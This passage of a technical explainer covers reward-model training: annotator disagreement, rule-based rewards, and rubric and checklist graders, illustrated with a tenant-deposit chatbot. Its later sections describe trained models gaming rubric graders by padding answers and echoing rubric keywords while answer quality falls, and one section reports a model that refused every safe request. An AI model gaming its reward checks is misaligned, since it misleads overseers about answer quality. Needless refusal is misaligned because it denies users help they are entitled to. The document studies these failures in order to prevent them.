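The four remedies are to fix the prompt, fix the instructions, remove careless labels, or keep the disagreement. The order matters because removing minority labels too early may discard the labels of annotators who understood the task.

A requester usually needs more labels before it can decide. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), on labels for hateful and offensive posts, points out that three annotators per post are too few to separate a careless label from a real difference in where people draw the line. A 2–1 split could be either. Extra annotators are expensive, so the requester can add perhaps seven for a sample of the contested pairs and ask each for a one-sentence reason. It can then work through these steps:

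1. **Check the prompt.** Two or three people who have not seen the answers write down what they think the user wants. If their versions differ, the requester adds the missing fact or accepts a clarifying question as a good answer, and has new answers judged.
2. **Check the instructions.** If annotators understand the question alike but their reasons rest on different standards, such as brevity and thoroughness, the requester states which one applies and has the affected pairs judged again. Detailed guidelines can raise agreement a great deal.
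3. **Check the labels.** If an annotator's reasons don't fit the answers, and the same person often fails golden questions, the requester removes that person's labels. If many careful people reverse their own choices on a pair, they may have no preference to report, and the pair should go instead.
4. **Decide whose view counts.** If careful people have understood both the question and the standard and still disagree, the requester settles questions of policy and an expert settles questions of fact. When annotators speak for the public, the disagreement stays in the data.

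Four pairs from the tenant project show how this works.

| Question and split | Reasons annotators gave | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "How long do I have?" 6–4 | Some thought of the deposit, others of an eviction notice | Repair the prompt, or reward an answer that asks which |
| "Can he keep my deposit for cleaning?" 5–5 | "Short and clear" against "covers everything" | Say in the instructions when extra detail is useful |
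| "When must he return the money?" 8–2 | Eight cite the 14-day limit; two write "good answer" for the one that says 30 | Check the two annotators on golden questions before removing their labels |
| "Should the chatbot advise me to withhold rent?" 6–4 | Both sides know the law and weigh the risk differently | Keep the split if annotators represent tenants; otherwise apply the policy |

Clarifying the instruction can help more than buying more labels. If a clearer instruction cut the group that reads "helpful" as "long" from 40% to 10%, A's share would rise from 58% to 82% and the gap from 0.32 to about 1.5.

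To preserve disagreement between annotators, the requester should store every label with an anonymous annotator number and train on all the labels or on their proportions, preferably with a reward model that can represent a spread of labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse views lose them if they end by selecting one target answer. For differences of taste, the chatbot can often avoid choosing for everyone. For example, it can give the tenant the 14-day deadline in two sentences and offer to draft the letter.

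## Writing rubrics for automated graders

A reward model has to learn from thousands of choices that a false deadline matters more than a friendly tone. A developer who already knows this can write it into a rubric and have an AI grader check every answer against it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that rubrics let people see why an answer got its score and control which qualities training rewards. They add that technical reports on several Chinese models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, describe rubric-like criteria, though often only in outline.

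Training with a rubric usually takes five steps:

1. People or an AI model write the criteria, such as "states the 14-day deadline".
2. They give each criterion a weight.
3. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one score.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, or the developer uses the scores to pick winners and losers for direct preference optimisation.

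The most common formula is a weighted sum:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the tenant chatbot's rubric gives 5 points for stating the 14-day deadline, 3 for explaining how to ask for the deposit in writing, and 2 for listing the deductions a landlord may make. Answer A is three sentences long and gives only the deadline. Answer B fills a page with a sample letter and a list of deductions, but says the landlord has 30 days. Both get 5 points out of 10, or a score of 0.5.

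Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with the average score of several answers to the same question. Because A and B have the same score, GRPO treats them as equally good, even though the deadline had the largest weight.

### OpenAI's rules for refusals

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems OpenAI had with human safety data. In one experiment, annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm, and some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new labels.

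The second problem came from an omission in the instructions. OpenAI had asked annotators to collect varied answers to each request, but had not said how many safe requests should have a needless refusal among their answers as a bad example, and only a third had one. The trained model then refused every safe request in the test, although the safety data made up 1% of the reward model's comparisons. The researchers had to add refusals by hand and train again.

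Earlier methods had already replaced some annotators with AI judges, but gave them guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful". An AI judge then has to decide for itself what counts as harmful, as an annotator with a vague instruction would. Mu and colleagues wrote much narrower rules:

1. They started from a policy that said which requests the model should refuse, which it should decline with sympathy and which it should answer.
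2. They split the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
3. They ranked combinations of these statements. For a harmful request, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above harmful content.
4. They labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the grader's prompts to match those labels.
5. An AI model wrote four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, and the researchers fitted weights that put the answers in the right order.

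The total reward adds the weighted statements to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p is the grader's probability that a statement is true, and w is the statement's weight. People wrote the rules, and an AI model applied them.

Researchers on the team then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

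| Training data | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety judgements | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-trained model avoided most of the needless refusals but produced slightly more unsafe content than the model trained on human safety data. On a combined measure of the two columns, the rule-trained model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for the model trained only on helpfulness data. The 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model could be due to chance, but other tests show a clearer benefit. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified 95% of the rule-trained model's answers as safe, compared with 86% for the helpfulness-only model.

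The annotators had detailed scoring guidelines and several months' experience with similar prompts, so this was not a comparison between clear rules and vague instructions. The rules' main advantage was probably that they applied directly to whatever the model wrote during training. If the model refused a safe request, it lost reward immediately, even if no one had thought to collect an example of that mistake.

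The method depends on the grader's accuracy in judging the statements, which ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. It also works better for refusals than for essays, whose quality is hard to break down into simple statements. Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for requirements such as "don't use slang" and human comparisons for qualities such as coherence.

### A rubric for each question

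A rule about apologies can apply to thousands of refusals, but a medical question needs its own criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

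The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the grader. In one version, the grader judged each criterion separately and a formula combined the judgments using the criteria's weights. In the other, the grader used the whole rubric to give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers trained models on ratings given without a rubric, ratings given with only the reference answer, and scores from a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise".

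The version with a single rating did best overall. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the version trained on ratings without a rubric. The fixed list did poorly because it missed what each question required.

The researchers then trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, sometimes with the physicians' own rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others, called HealthBench-1k.

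| Basis for the grader's rating | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only if the model had seen a good answer before writing them. Rubrics written without one barely improved on grading with the reference answer alone, although the paper describes even these as significantly better.

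Gunjal and colleagues also varied the contents of the model-written rubrics. Using all criteria scored 37.2% and using only the essential ones scored 34.9%, so the less important criteria seem to have helped. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. They suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter.

The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. In one of the paper's sample rubrics, a pitfall describes the mistake (the answer "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection), while in another, a pitfall describes avoiding a mistake (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). If the formula adds points whenever a pitfall criterion is true, it rewards the mistake in the first case. Rubric writers can avoid this by phrasing every criterion so that "yes" is good, or by marking which ones describe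 faults.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used sample answers to help predict mistakes. Four small models answered each instruction, then a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail and turned these into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. This method produced checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. Checklists written from the instruction alone tended to repeat it, and chatbots trained with them did worse on two of three benchmarks.

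The grader scored each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When code could check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, they also averaged in the result of a small program. They then used the weighted scores to choose the preferred and rejected responses for direct preference optimisation.

Checklist grading was the only method tested that improved the chatbot on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of prompts on which the chatbot met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with a conventional reward model gave better results on two tests of general conversation but made the chatbot worse at following detailed constraints. Checklist grading was poor at identifying unsafe answers, and grading everything took about four days on eight high-end processors. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut that time by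 more than half but made the grades somewhat less reliable.

### How precise a criterion should be

Shan and Shao suggest that smaller graders may need precise criteria while larger ones can work with broader wording. They base this partly on *EvoLM*, in which Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that helped a small grader tell better answers from worse ones. No person wrote rubrics or labelled answers. Some training pairs consisted of a recent answer and an earlier one from the chatbot, with the recent answer treated as better.

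As training went on, the criteria became longer and more concrete. Their average length rose from 59 to 112 characters, while the number of criteria stayed at three or four. The share of criteria that were only labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a geometry problem, one rubric put most of the weight on whether the answer gave "the correct maximum area of 144", so the grader could look for that number and no longer had to follow the proof.

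These rubrics raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 26.2% to 46.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader and from 39.7% to 62.4% for an 8-billion-parameter grader. The larger grader gained more, which doesn't fit the idea that larger graders need precision less. Two graders from other model families gained little or got slightly worse. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small graders most, but they compared having a rubric with having none, not precise criteria with broad ones. It is therefore plausible but not established that smaller graders need more precise rubrics, and a developer should test several wordings on the grader it plans to use.

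Precise rubrics are also risky, because if the model that writes one gets a number wrong, such as an area, training will reward that wrong number every time.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show which wordings lead graders to make mistakes. They trained chatbots on medical and scientific questions using automatically generated rubrics, and compared the grader's verdicts with those of three stronger AI judges. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had started to mark as met and measured the share that all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training, while with a stronger grader it stayed between 15% and 21%.

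The researchers sorted about 53,000 of these mistakes into three types. The examples and remedies in the table apply them to the tenant chatbot.

| What the grader did | Share | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion with several parts | 36% | It gave credit for "states the deadline and how to ask in writing" when the answer only gave the deadline | Split the criterion |
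| Treated something unstated as stated | 35% | It assumed that the answer had told the tenant to keep a copy of the letter | Have the grader quote the sentence |
| Accepted something related but different | 29% | It accepted a general discussion of deposits as the 14-day rule | Name the exact fact |

The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Better wording may therefore still help as graders improve.

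### When higher scores mean worse answers

Even a perfect grader would not make up for a rubric that omits something important. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger grader, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers attribute this to rubrics that don't mention important faults.

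*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to the weighted sum. Its main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, again with model-written rubrics. The researchers measured the answers' coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how well answers met HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is how well they met separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria, and its verdicts matched physicians' almost as well as physicians' matched one another's.

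Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two AI judges also compared answers without seeing a rubric. Among the medical pairs with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% and the other in 94%. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

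To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra rubric item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore increase its reward by leaving out the most important advice and naming one more rubric item.

The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time.

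| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

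Neither shorter answers nor heavier weights helped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that a single rating worked better than a sum. The paper's own method, in the last row, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition such as "delays urgent care". An answer that meets this condition fails the group, whatever else it contains.

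Even with the best of these rewards, the trained model scored more than 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection worked much better, scoring 66.3. The collection's creators had used rubric scores to pick each example from six candidates, so a rubric may be safer for choosing among a few answers than as a target for hundreds of training steps. But the examples may also have come from a stronger model, which could explain the higher score.

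The damage varied by subject. In creative writing and general dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model more often than not. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of decided pairs and the other in 90%. A developer who relies on a single AI judge to check for this problem could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Scoring the pattern of verdicts

Answers A and B tied because a sum keeps only the total and discards which criteria each answer met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, propose Rubric Response Theory, which keeps the pattern. It borrows from the statistics of school exams, where a correct answer to a hard question is different evidence from a correct answer to an easy one. The probability that an answer meets a criterion is

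P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the answer's overall quality and b is the criterion's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when z = b. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the wording of the criterion, and continues training as the chatbot changes. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, shrunk slightly towards zero.

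Across four datasets, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 73.4% of the criteria when trained with ordinary GRPO, and 1.7 percentage points more when trained with the method. On the hardest criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method made almost no difference on two other models, lowering one result by 0.2 points and raising the other by 0.1. Each figure comes from a single training run.

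Its clearest benefit may be that it requires less grading. The same estimates show which criteria are most informative, and grading only half of the criteria gave nearly the same average score as ordinary GRPO with all of them graded.

The 1.7 points measure how many criteria the answers met. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this kind of score rose while the answers got worse. The method did make answers shorter, which is a good sign but doesn't show that people would prefer them. A model wrote the rubrics for at least one of the four datasets, the science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

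The tenant example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose the deadline is the hardest criterion (b = 1), the written request is average (b = 0) and the deductions are easy (b = −1).

| How the verdicts combine | Answer A (deadline only) | Answer B (letter and deductions) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 5 |
| Deadline and written request must both hold to earn their 8 points | 0 | 2 |
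| No points without the correct deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Rubric Response Theory, all criteria equally sharp | −0.25 | 0.34 |
| Rubric Response Theory, deadline twice as sharp | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Rubric Response Theory breaks the tie, but not always in A's favour. It ignores the weights of 5, 3 and 2 and instead estimates how strongly each verdict indicates general quality. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all criteria measure one shared quality, but here they don't, since a long answer can meet the easy criteria and still mislead the tenant. Grouping can also backfire by giving A no points for a correct deadline while B keeps its 2 points for the deductions. If one mistake makes an answer useless, the simplest solution is to give the answer no points unless it states the correct fact.

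### Rewriting "explains the tenant's rights"

A developer can improve a criterion by imagining how a chatbot might meet it without helping anyone.

| Criterion | Answer that meets it without helping |
|---|---|
| "Explains the tenant's rights" | "You have important rights, which I have explained." |
| "Mentions the 14-day deadline" | "Deadlines of 7, 14 or 30 days may apply." |
| "Says that this landlord must return the deposit within 14 days" and, as a separate criterion, "Gives no other deadline for returning it" | An answer with the right deadline in its ninth paragraph, after a history of tenancy law |

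Shan and Shao describe the first trick as repeating the rubric's keywords without doing the work. The last answer satisfies even two precise criteria, so the rubric also needs a check on the answer as a whole. Viswanathan and colleagues added such a check after their early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The check was whether the response addressed the request directly, contained no off-topic material, and used a suitable tone.

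For the tenant chatbot, the grader could answer three separate questions:

> **Overall check.** Would the tenant know from the first few sentences what to do next? Is the answer free of false statements that could make the tenant lose money or a legal right? Does most of the answer deal with the tenant's question?

A program then passes the answer only if all three replies are "yes". With one long criterion instead, the grader might pass an answer that meets only part of it.

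Failing the check should reduce the whole score, not just the points for one item. Viswanathan and colleagues gave their check the maximum weight of 100, but an answer that fails it and meets four other items of the same weight still scores 80%. The tenant rubric could instead halve the score of any answer that fails. A padded answer that meets every criterion but fails the check would then drop from 10 points to 5, while a short one that gives the deadline and explains how to ask in writing would keep its 8.

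Reducing a failed answer's reward to zero would be stricter but could stop the chatbot from learning. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and there are none if every answer fails. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into one pass-or-fail item, about two thirds of the groups of answers received identical rewards.

Researchers have proposed other defences against gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training, so the chatbot can't rely on any single one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in model-written rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give graders known biases to see when a chatbot begins to exploit one.

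The developer also needs to know when to stop training. With the weak grader, the HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger grader from another model family scores the same answers every 20 steps, and a growing gap between the two graders' scores is a warning. For the tenant chatbot, the two housing lawyers could also compare 100 pairs of answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the old answers even though the rubric score has risen, the developer should go back to the earlier version and ask the lawyers what the new answers got wrong.
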